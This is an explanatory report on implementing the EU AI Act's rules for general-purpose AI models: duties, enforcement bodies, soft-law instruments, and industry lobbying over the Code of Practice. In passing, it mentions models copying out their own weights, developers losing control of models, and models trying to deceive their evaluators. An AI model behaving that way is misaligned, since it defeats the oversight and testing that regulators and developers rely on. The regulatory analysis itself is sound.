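# How the EU AI Act's Rules for General-Purpose AI Are Turned into Practice, and How Frontier Developers Take Part

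## What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models and who applies it

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year. Most of the Act covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that sorts job applications, with stricter rules for riskier products. Chapter V, a much shorter part, covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the large models on which many such products run. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples.

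A few broad articles in Chapter V set out what the companies behind these models must achieve. Most of the detail on how to achieve it is in later documents that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has issued or organised since 2025.

### Models, systems and providers

The Act distinguishes AI models from the systems that contain them. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, describes models as essential components that "do not constitute AI systems on their own" (quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, 2026). A model becomes part of a system once someone adds other components, such as a user interface. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT, the service people use to talk to it, is a system. If a software firm builds a tax assistant on GPT-5 and sells it, that assistant is another system, and the Act calls the firm a downstream provider.

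Which rules apply depends on this distinction between systems and models. The rules for systems depend mostly on how the system is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, with a ban on practices such as social scoring at the top, followed by strict requirements for uses such as scoring exams or sorting CVs. The duties for GPAI models do not vary with use in this way, so a provider owes the same documentation whether its customers use the model to write poems or to screen job applicants. Both sets of rules can apply to one product. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by taking its own actions, typically contains a GPAI model and counts as a system, so the Commission's published FAQ applies both sets to agents.

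The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the legal definition of a GPAI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream products, regardless of how the model reaches the market. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Commission acknowledges that the definition gives companies no specific criteria for judging their own models. Its later guidelines on scope give an indicative criterion based on the amount of computation used to train a model.

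The Act places heavier duties on providers of a smaller class of models, GPAI models with systemic risk. A systemic risk is one that is specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", affects the EU market significantly, and can spread at scale through the products built on the model. The effect on the market can come from the model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the boundary of the class moves as those models improve. To make this definition usable, the Act presumes that a model belongs to the class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary steps of computer arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

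A provider is whoever develops a GPAI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Placing on the market means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, and a free release can count. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that Article 2 covers providers wherever they are based. OpenAI in San Francisco has the same duties as Mistral in Paris, and must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market there. Only providers have duties under Chapter V. An employer that buys its staff licences for a model already on the market does not become a provider and does not have to check whether the model complies.

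### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 covers GPAI models in general. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which carries the text as amended to 27 July 2026, lists four main duties:

- The provider draws up technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. It keeps the documentation up to date and hands it over when the authorities ask. Annex XI to the Act lists the minimum contents.
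- The provider gives information to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. They must be able to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum here, and the provider may still protect its trade secrets.
- The provider adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, it must identify and respect the reservations by which rights holders exclude their works from text and data mining.
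- The provider publishes a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models.

A provider is exempt from the first two duties if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the architecture and information on usage. The Commission reasons that such a release already provides transparency. The release does not necessarily show what data went into the model or how the developer dealt with copyright, so the other two duties still apply. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

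*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, places four more duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, placing on the market or use. They must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Finally, they must provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, so that nobody steals or leaks the weights.

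The AI Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, although the incident duty in Article 55 applies to models. Article 3 defines it as a malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission interprets the duty as covering the same harms when they involve models, and adds serious cybersecurity breaches. These include the escape of a model's parameters, even when the model itself copies them out.

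Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model passes the 10^25 threshold, or after the provider learns that it will.

### Who applies the rules

National authorities are mainly responsible for supervising AI systems. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities and contact points, but by March 2026 the Commission had listed contact points for only eight of the 27, according to Marcelin. GPAI models do not depend on these authorities, because the Commission alone supervises and enforces the rules for them.

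The Commission enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models through the AI Office. The Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission, not a separate agency, and a reference to one is legally a reference to the other. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page, the Office can evaluate GPAI models, demand information and corrective measures from providers, and apply sanctions. The sanctions include fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

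The Office may not have enough people for this. In June 2026 it employed more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the policy organisation Pour Demain judged the Office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for GPAI supervision alone by 2030. The gap between the safety unit's current staff and that recommendation is large, but the two figures are not directly comparable because other units also deal with GPAI models.

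The AI Office also supervises some AI systems. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), the amendment to the Act in force since 27 July 2026, gives the Office exclusive competence over a system built on a GPAI model when the same corporate group develops both, with some exceptions. Under this rule, the Office would ordinarily supervise ChatGPT, while a national authority would still supervise the independent firm's tax assistant.

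Three advisory bodies surround the Office, and none of them can give a company a binding order.

According to the European Commission's *Article 65* page, the AI Board has one representative per member state, and the AI Office attends without a vote. The Board advises the Commission on guidelines and draft implementing acts, and gives opinions on formal warnings about general-purpose AI models. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that at its tenth meeting, on 18 November 2026, the Board endorsed rules for an elected chair with a two-year term.

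The Scientific Panel has a more direct role in enforcement. Its 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026, can issue a "qualified alert" when they suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert needs a simple majority and allows the Commission to request information, evaluate the model, request measures or designate the model as one with systemic risk. With the support of one third of its members, the panel can also propose that the Commission demand documents from a provider, though the AI Office may refuse. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models.

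The Advisory Forum has a broader membership and is less involved in individual cases. The Commission chose its 174 members from more than 700 applicants across industry, civil society and academia. The Forum gives opinions and recommendations when the Board or the Commission asks for them. The European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* page lists the European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI among its permanent members.

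### When the rules apply

The GPAI duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them, including by fines, began only on 2 August 2026. In the grace period between those dates, the Commission told providers that it expected compliance and asked them to send overdue notifications of systemic-risk models without further delay. It also accepted that some companies could not carry out the harder measures at once, and promised to treat those working through the code of practice as acting in good faith. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the AI Office can now enforce the GPAI rules, and describes a confidential channel through which people who work with a provider can report violations.

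Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats every version that a provider develops from one large pre-training run (the initial, most expensive stage of training) as the same model. A company can therefore release a product under a new name in 2026 and still benefit from the later deadline, if a model from the same run was on the market before 2 August 2025. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether the later deadline applies, because that can depend on unpublished details of the training.

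The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, but the delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over GPAI providers, as Lawfare noted while the amendment was still being negotiated.

### What an engineer cannot learn from Article 55

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer, a company whose models are among the most capable in the world, has to plan tests of whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Article 55 requires evaluation "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art".

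Article 55 does not rank the kinds of test that might in some sense count as state of the art. In virology, one option is a cheap multiple-choice exam that a computer can mark in minutes. Another is to have specialists spend weeks trying to extract usable laboratory instructions from the model. A third is to have novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model's help, which takes far longer and costs far more. The results may differ, because a model can do well in the exam and still be of little use to a novice in the laboratory. Article 55 also leaves open whether to switch off the model's trained refusals, how many attempts to allow, whether to bring in outside testers, and what result should stop the release.

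Neither Article 55 nor the definition in Article 3 names biological weapons. Article 55 refers only to "systemic risks", and Article 3 defines these in terms of broad harms, such as those to public health and public security. The Commission's enforcement notice of August 2026 is more specific and lists biological incidents among the risks, along with chemical, nuclear and radiological ones. It also mentions threats to fundamental rights, harmful manipulation, cyber offence and the loss of control over a model.

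The phrase's requirements can also conflict. A protocol becomes standardised after many people have used it and agreed on its form, which takes time. Methods for testing frontier models change quickly, and a test that distinguished strong models from weak ones last year may no longer do so. The most widely accepted test may therefore be outdated, while the newest method may not yet have a standard form.

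The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 describes the duty more concretely. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) points to Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter, which call for scientifically rigorous evaluations that target specific risks through described scenarios and match how people will use the model. According to *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), the code also contains a non-exhaustive list of capabilities and propensities (behavioural tendencies) that a developer must evaluate.

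Other phrases in the two articles are just as open to interpretation, including the "adequate" level of cybersecurity and the "sufficiently detailed" summary. One argument for such wording is that a law prescribing particular tests in 2024 would have needed amendment almost at once, and the European Commission describes the Act as flexible and "future-proof". But without a fixed standard in the Act, companies can't tell from the text how much testing will satisfy the AI Office, and the Office has no set threshold for proving that a company tested too little.

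The Act therefore provides for further documents, including guidelines, codes of practice, templates and technical standards. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested, and following one brings a legal presumption of compliance for the duties it covers. A provider that uses neither has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance, and the Commission decides whether they are good enough.

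## The documents that fill in the Act and the legal force of each

The documents that supplement the AI Act differ in who writes them and whether companies must follow them. The Commission adopts delegated acts and implementing acts under powers in the Act, and both are binding law. Harmonised standards, codes of practice and guidelines do not bind companies, although a company that departs from them may have to explain more fully how it complies with the Act. A template binds companies only if an article of the Act requires them to use it.

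| Instrument | Who drafts it | Who has a say | Who adopts it | Whom it binds | Can a court set it aside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | Commission | Member-state experts; Parliament and Council can veto | Commission | Everyone it covers | Yes |
| Implementing act | Commission | Committee of member states, by vote | Commission | Everyone it covers | Yes |
| Harmonised standard | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, at the Commission's request | National standards bodies, industry, other interested groups | The standards body; the Commission then publishes a reference to it | Nobody | EU courts can interpret it and review the decision to publish the reference |
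| Code of practice | For GPAI models, independent experts whom the AI Office appointed | Providers, civil society, academics, member states | Providers sign; the Commission assesses adequacy | Nobody by law; signatories make a voluntary commitment | Untested; courts can review decisions that rely on it |
| Guidelines | Commission | AI Board, often the public | Commission | Nobody outside the Commission | Rarely by direct action; courts are free to disagree with them |
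| Training-summary template | AI Office | Participants in the drafting of the Code | AI Office | All GPAI providers, through Article 53 | Untested |

Article 53 requires the use of the training-summary template, so the template applies to companies that refused to sign the Code as well as to signatories. The Code's transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model, but the Act does not require companies to use it.

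### Delegated and implementing acts

A delegated act can change non-essential parts of the Act itself. For GPAI models, the Commission can use delegated acts to change the 10^25 threshold, update the criteria for designating a model as one with systemic risk, and revise the documentation lists in Annexes XI and XII. It consults experts from the member states while drafting, and the Parliament and the Council receive the documents at the same time as those experts. Either institution can block the act by objecting within three months, or within six if one of them asks for an extension. Either can also withdraw the Commission's power to adopt such acts. Under the signed text of the amended Article 97, the power over GPAI models runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless either institution objects.

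An implementing act sets out how to carry out a law without changing the law itself. Under the "examination procedure", which applies to the measures that matter most here, the Commission must submit its draft to a committee of member-state representatives and normally cannot adopt it if a qualified majority votes against it. The Parliament has no veto and can only object that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, on the procedure for enforcement against GPAI providers, is one such act.

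The EU courts can annul both kinds of act. A company has about two months to sue and must show that the act concerns it directly, which is often difficult. It can also wait until the Commission applies the act in a decision against it and then argue that the act is unlawful.

### What a provider gains from a standard, a code or a guideline

A developer planning tests for biological-weapons risk would be in a different legal position depending on whether it followed a harmonised standard, the Code or a Commission guideline.

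If a harmonised standard described such tests and the developer followed it, the developer would be presumed to have met whatever part of Article 55 the standard covers. The Commission would have to rebut that presumption before it could find a breach. Private organisations write these standards, but the Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law and that the Court can interpret it.

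A developer that follows the Code may cite its adherence to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission still decides whether it has complied. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) states in its objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". In principle, a signatory could therefore carry out every measure in the Code and still breach Article 55. The Commission would probably find such a case awkward to argue, since it has judged the Code adequate.

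A guideline sets out how the Commission interprets the Act. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, and it may reject the Commission's. Guidelines still constrain the Commission to some extent, because the Court has held in other fields that the Commission cannot depart from its own published rules of practice without giving reasons. A developer fined for following a guideline would therefore have a good argument against the fine, but no presumption of compliance.

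In recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus, the Parliament and the Council write that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity. Even a law firm got this wrong, writing in Mondaq's *AI Act a look back at the controversial publication of the first* that signing the Code should bring "a presumption of compliance".

### How a code becomes adequate

Article 56 governs codes of practice for GPAI models. It allows the AI Office to invite providers and national authorities to help draft them, with support from civil society, academics and other experts. A code should contain clear objectives and commitments or measures, with performance indicators where appropriate. Participants should report regularly on what they have done.

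A finished code needs an adequacy assessment before providers can rely on it. The 2024 wording, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 56 Codes of practice* (2024), required the AI Office and the AI Board to assess whether a code covered the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and to publish the result. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* records that the Commission found the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, one day before the GPAI duties began to apply, and that the Board was to issue its own assessment. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that both bodies endorsed the Code.

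The assessment determines whether the commitments in the code's text cover the legal duties. It does not certify any company or model, and a positive result does not establish that a particular developer's tests are good enough or that the AI Office will accept its reports.

The 2024 wording also allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union", but the meaning of that phrase was unclear. On the broadest reading, every provider would have had to demonstrate compliance through the code, including those that had refused to sign it, such as Meta. Article 53 also referred to an "approved" code without specifying whether a finding of adequacy counted as approval or whether the Commission had to adopt an implementing act first.

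### What the Digital Omnibus changed in Article 56

The Omnibus, now law as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), replaced the whole of Article 56(6) and removed the power to give a code general validity. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. According to Recital 41, an implementing act to approve a code is not strictly necessary because a code has limited legal effect. The recital also settles the question about approval by accepting that providers can rely on a code once the Commission has assessed it as adequate. It cites Article 54(2) for this, but that provision deals with authorised representatives. The rule on relying on codes for models with systemic risk is in Article 55(2), so the reference looks like a mistake.

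The amendment also gives the assessment to the Commission alone, which must take "utmost account of the opinion of the Board". Replacing the AI Office with the Commission makes little legal difference, because the Office is part of the Commission. The change is greater for the Board, which is made up of member states' representatives. It used to share responsibility for the assessment and now advises on it, although it still monitors with the Commission whether a code is achieving its objectives.

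The Future of Life Institute's online *Article 56* page shows the new paragraph together with the old one, so readers could mistake the old sentence on general validity, which the Omnibus deleted, for current law.

The Commission may still be able to impose binding rules in place of a code. Article 56(9), which the Omnibus did not change, allows it to adopt common rules by implementing act if a code "cannot be finalised" by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds it inadequate. It is unclear whether the Commission could still use this power if it later decided that the Code was inadequate. The date in the article seems to apply only to an unfinished code, but Recital 117 of the original Act attaches a time limit to both conditions, which suggests that the power was meant for the start of the regime. The article carries more weight than the recital, but a provider could cite the recital to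 challenge such rules in court.

### The code on marking AI-generated content

The same procedure applies to the 2026 code of practice on transparency of AI-generated content, known as the marking code. Article 50 of the Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that machines can detect that it is AI-generated. It also requires companies and public bodies that publish deepfakes or certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest to disclose that the content is artificial.

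The marking code supports these duties in the way the GPAI Code supports Articles 53 and 55. It is voluntary, and the Commission assesses its adequacy after hearing the Board. The European Commission explains in its questions and answers that the GPAI Code deals mainly with information that providers give to authorities and downstream companies, while the marking code covers what people see when they encounter AI output. A company such as OpenAI may need both, the GPAI Code for its model and the marking code for the product built on it.

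The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a marking code by implementing act, but kept its power to adopt common rules if it deems a code inadequate. Unlike the equivalent power for GPAI models, this power is not tied to a date. The Commission can therefore use the prospect of binding rules to put pressure on companies whenever they revise the marking code, but its ability to do the same with the GPAI Code is less certain.

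### Late documents and postponed duties

Article 56 required codes of practice to be ready by 2 May 2025. The Commission published the GPAI Code on 10 July, more than two months late, as Agence Europe's *'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice' unveiled in extremis by European Commission* noted. Providers' duties still began on schedule, which left them 23 days to study the Code, but they faced no fines for the first year.

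The delays were worse for high-risk AI systems. The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines, with practical examples, on which systems count as high-risk. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline for the harmonised standards on high-risk systems that the Commission had requested in May 2023. Without the guidelines, a company could not be sure whether its product was high-risk. Even a company that knew it was covered had no agreed technical method for complying and no presumption of conformity, because the standards were unfinished.

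Parliament and the Council responded by postponing the duties. They now apply to stand-alone systems in sensitive areas, such as recruitment, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. The Omnibus took effect six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

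In recital 40, the Parliament and the Council cite late standards and guidance, and the slow appointment of national authorities, as reasons for the postponement. Delays to non-binding documents therefore helped postpone binding duties for thousands of companies. The postponement does not cover the Commission's own duty to issue the high-risk guidelines, because the new timetable expressly excludes Article 6(5), which contains that duty. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to issue further guidelines, including a set due by 1 August 2027 on how the high-risk rules fit with EU product-safety law.

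*La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reported that the Commission published its guidelines on Article 50, which includes the marking duties, on 20 July 2026, 13 days before the article applied. Only providers whose systems were already on the market received an extension, until 2 December 2026, to mark their output.

### Standards for general-purpose models

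No published harmonised standard covers GPAI models, so no GPAI provider can yet claim a presumption of conformity. The Commission's 2023 request to CEN and CENELEC for standards concerned high-risk systems. The Omnibus requires the Commission to make another request, but that one concerns high-risk systems that must also comply with product-safety law.

Legally, the Code is a stopgap until a standard exists, but it may last a long time. Even if the Commission requested a standard tomorrow, the standards bodies would have to get industry and national delegations to agree on questions that specialists still dispute, such as how to test whether a model is trying to deceive its evaluators. Experience with standards for high-risk systems suggests this would take years.

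The Act also provides for "common specifications", technical rules that the Commission adopts by implementing act when standards are not delivered or are inadequate. These can cover GPAI models and give the same presumption of conformity as a standard. But the Commission can adopt them only after it has requested a standard and the request has failed in one of the ways the Act lists. As long as it has not requested a standard for GPAI models, it cannot adopt common specifications for them.

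### The argument over soft law

Lawyers call documents such as the Code and the guidelines soft law, because they influence conduct without binding anyone. The usual argument for soft law is that it can be written and changed quickly. Parliament and the Council took more than three years to agree on the AI Act after the Commission proposed it in April 2021, and ChatGPT appeared in the middle of the negotiations. By contrast, the Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years and can organise an update sooner if the technology changes.

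The record so far only partly supports this argument. The Code took about a year to write, from July 2024 to July 2025. The Omnibus took less than eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to signature, even though both Parliament and the Council had to approve it. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Code's drafters started with almost nothing, while the Omnibus amended an existing law under a pressing deadline. Still, it shows that legislators can act quickly when they want to, sometimes faster than a voluntary document can be written.

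Expertise is a better reason to use soft law. The independent experts who drafted the Code could judge how many attempts a tester should make to get past a model's safeguards, which few members of Parliament could do, and they heard from providers and critics while drafting it. Soft law also lets a company use a better method than the one in the document if it can convince the Commission.

The main objection is that some of these details are political decisions, such as how much risk the public should have to accept from a new model. Neither Article 55 nor the Code sets an acceptable level. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* shows that Commitment 4 has signatories specify their own criteria for acceptable risk and then decide whether to go ahead. Parliament and the Council left the question to the Code, which leaves it to the companies, subject to the AI Office's supervision.

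Commitment 6, on security, contains another such decision. Article 55 makes no exceptions to its cybersecurity duty, but the Code exempts a model from its security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The exemption is sensible because a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one available for free. But no elected body voted on the exemption, and it covers more models each time a company releases a stronger open one.

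The European Commission replies that the Code "does not impose obligations" and only helps companies meet those already in the Act. This is correct about the Code's legal form but less convincing where the Act's wording is vague, because whoever makes a vague duty specific also decides how demanding it is. Christoph Winter, general editor of a legal commentary on the GPAI rules, says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". When the Commission chooses between two reasonable readings in a guideline, it can make the law stricter or looser without a vote in Parliament.

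Documents that interpret the Code are also starting to appear. In October 2026 the European Commission's digital department published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The study examines the commitment's wording, context and purpose, as lawyers do with statutes, and adds a detailed checklist for providers. Neither the checklist nor the commitment is law, but a compliance officer would be unwise to ignore the checklist, because the department that published it includes the AI Office.

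Parliament and the Council wrote codes of practice into the Act and can remove them, which weakens the complaint that the Commission has taken power from the two institutions. However, neither institution's opening position included codes. Negotiators added them in closed talks at the end of 2023, after France, Germany and Italy had argued for self-regulation of the largest models, so the public had little chance to debate the idea before it became law.

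Soft law is easier to justify for testing methods, which change quickly and need specialists, than for decisions about acceptable risk and exemptions. Parliament can veto a delegated act that moves the 10^25 threshold, but not a revised Code that changes what a provider above the threshold promises to do. Judges might not examine such a promise until a provider challenges a Commission penalty in court.

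## How the Code of Practice was drafted and what developers did to shape it

Thirteen independent experts wrote the GPAI Code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. The AI Office appointed them and organised the process. About a thousand participants from companies, universities, authors' associations and campaign groups could comment on the drafts. GPAI model developers could also discuss the text with the experts in separate workshops, which campaigners criticised as privileged access.

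### Who wrote the Code and who could comment

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024 and gave them until 25 August to sign up. It also held a public consultation, which drew almost 430 submissions. Homo Digitalis (2024), a Greek digital-rights group, answered the questionnaire in September. The questions covered transparency, copyright, and how companies should identify and manage systemic risks. The AI Office promised to base the first draft on the answers.

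Drafting formally began on 30 September 2024 with an online plenary, a meeting of all participants. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) puts attendance at nearly 1,000. When the Commission announced the final text, it cited input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, gives a figure of nearly 400. It counts the organisations that the AI Office approved, while the Commission's figures probably count individuals.

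The plenary had four working groups:

- Group 1 dealt with transparency and copyright. Its chairs were Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor.
- Group 2, under the AI researcher Matthias Samwald, dealt with identifying and assessing systemic risks.
- Group 3, under the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, dealt with technical ways to reduce those risks.
- Group 4, under Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, dealt with risk management and governance inside companies.

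These five chairs and eight vice-chairs wrote the drafts and decided which comments to accept. Participants had no vote, but they could apply to speak at working-group meetings, and they sent written comments through online forms. COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) reproduces the form for the first draft. Participants rated the draft from 1 to 5, had 2,000 characters for general remarks, and commented on particular measures in separate sections.

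The timetable was tight. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, and participants had two weeks to respond. The second followed on 19 December, with comments due by noon on 15 January 2025, according to the form that COMMUNIA (2025) filled in. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* reports that the chairs had planned to publish the third draft in the week of 17 February but postponed it to take account of feedback and make the text legally robust. It appeared on 11 March, and participants sent their last comments at the end of that month. The chairs then worked on the final text in private until the Commission published it on 10 July.

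### How developers reached the drafters

According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the Code is addressed mainly to providers, and the workshops would let them speak directly with the chairs in all four drafting rounds.

The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, before the chairs had released any draft. The chairs led the discussion and could question companies about their consultation answers. The meeting followed Chatham House rules, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised to send high-level minutes to everyone in the plenary, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said participants never received them. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* names both the public consultation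 and this workshop as the basis of the first draft.

Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. They included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral was among the European invitees.

Companies also complained to the Commission. In a private meeting in January 2025, Google said that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers in the process.

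Developers could also try to influence the Code through national governments, whose representatives sit on the AI Board. At that time, the Board shared the task of assessing the finished Code. In the lobby register of the German parliament, the Bundestag, the entry *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) lists six papers that Google sent to three ministries and to members of parliament. Google sent one of them, which is 102 pages long, to the economy ministry on 15 January 2025, the day comments on the second draft were due. The register's entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) lists six papers from Microsoft, all addressed to the economy ministry.

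Some of the pressure was public. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. About a week later, at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". In a later letter to the Commission, the US government's mission to the EU criticised the Code as too burdensome.

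The Code is voluntary, so threatening not to sign it gave companies leverage. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the big companies' signatures, and that the drafters would therefore make enough concessions to get them.

### What Google, Microsoft and Meta asked for

All three companies argued that the second draft went beyond the Act. Meta called it "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. In its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which it sent to the German finance ministry in February 2025, Google wrote that the draft revived ideas legislators had debated and rejected.

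Many of Google's detailed requests concerned disclosure. It wanted to report a model's size as a range instead of an exact number, and said that disclosing details of its training infrastructure and energy use could create security vulnerabilities. It also objected to drafting and releasing reports every six months, because this would take essential staff away from other work.

Microsoft made similar points about trade secrets in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*. Microsoft also objected to a measure committing companies to spend a specific percentage of their engineering hours, arguing that this would lock in current risk assessment methods and discourage companies from automating them.

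In April 2025 Microsoft responded to the third draft with *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. It asked the drafters to:

- make external assessment optional
- drop the duty to report "near-misses", so that companies would report only confirmed serious incidents
- limit multilingual safety tests to the languages a company claims to support
- remove a detailed risk submission due four weeks after a company first notifies the Commission of a model.

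Microsoft explained that this submission would usually be due before training had finished, and therefore before the company could run the evaluations that reveal most about a model's risks. Developers are well placed to notice practical problems like this. The request on near-misses is harder to defend on practical grounds, since a near-miss can expose a weakness before anyone is hurt. Microsoft argued that the term's scope was unclear and that the Act covers only confirmed incidents.

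The complaint that the Code went beyond the Act was often hard to settle. For example, Article 55 does not specify who should run evaluations, so a measure requiring outside testers could be an extra duty or a reasonable reading of the existing one.

### The dispute over which risks count as systemic

The disagreement about discrimination comes from the Act's definition of systemic risk. The definition mentions fundamental rights, and recital 110 refers to harmful bias and discrimination, but the definition covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. An old, small model can discriminate against job applicants as badly as a new one, so there is a legal argument for leaving discrimination out.

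In the first draft, the chairs listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, manipulation, and the use of models to automate AI research. The second draft kept "large-scale, illegal discrimination" on the main list and added a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration", which Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 described as optional for companies.

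Google and Microsoft asked the drafters to move discrimination to the optional category. They used identical wording in papers to member states, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, which saw both papers. The chairs moved it there in the third draft.

The two companies' identical wording suggests that they coordinated or copied from a common source, such as a trade association. It does not show that their request caused the change, because the chairs could have made the same change based on the Act's definition. In their introduction to the third draft, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs write in general terms about streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the text.

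The third draft required companies to examine the risk of discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Van der Geest objected that companies would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three working groups, protested that the draft also made the assessment of risks to privacy and democratic processes optional. According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text" that legislators had agreed on.

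Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the problem to the Act itself. They see no clear reason why discrimination should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. A biased model that many companies build on can spread the same errors through hiring, lending and content moderation, however advanced it is. On this view, the Code's drafters could not have fully solved the problem because they had to work within the Act's definition of systemic risk.

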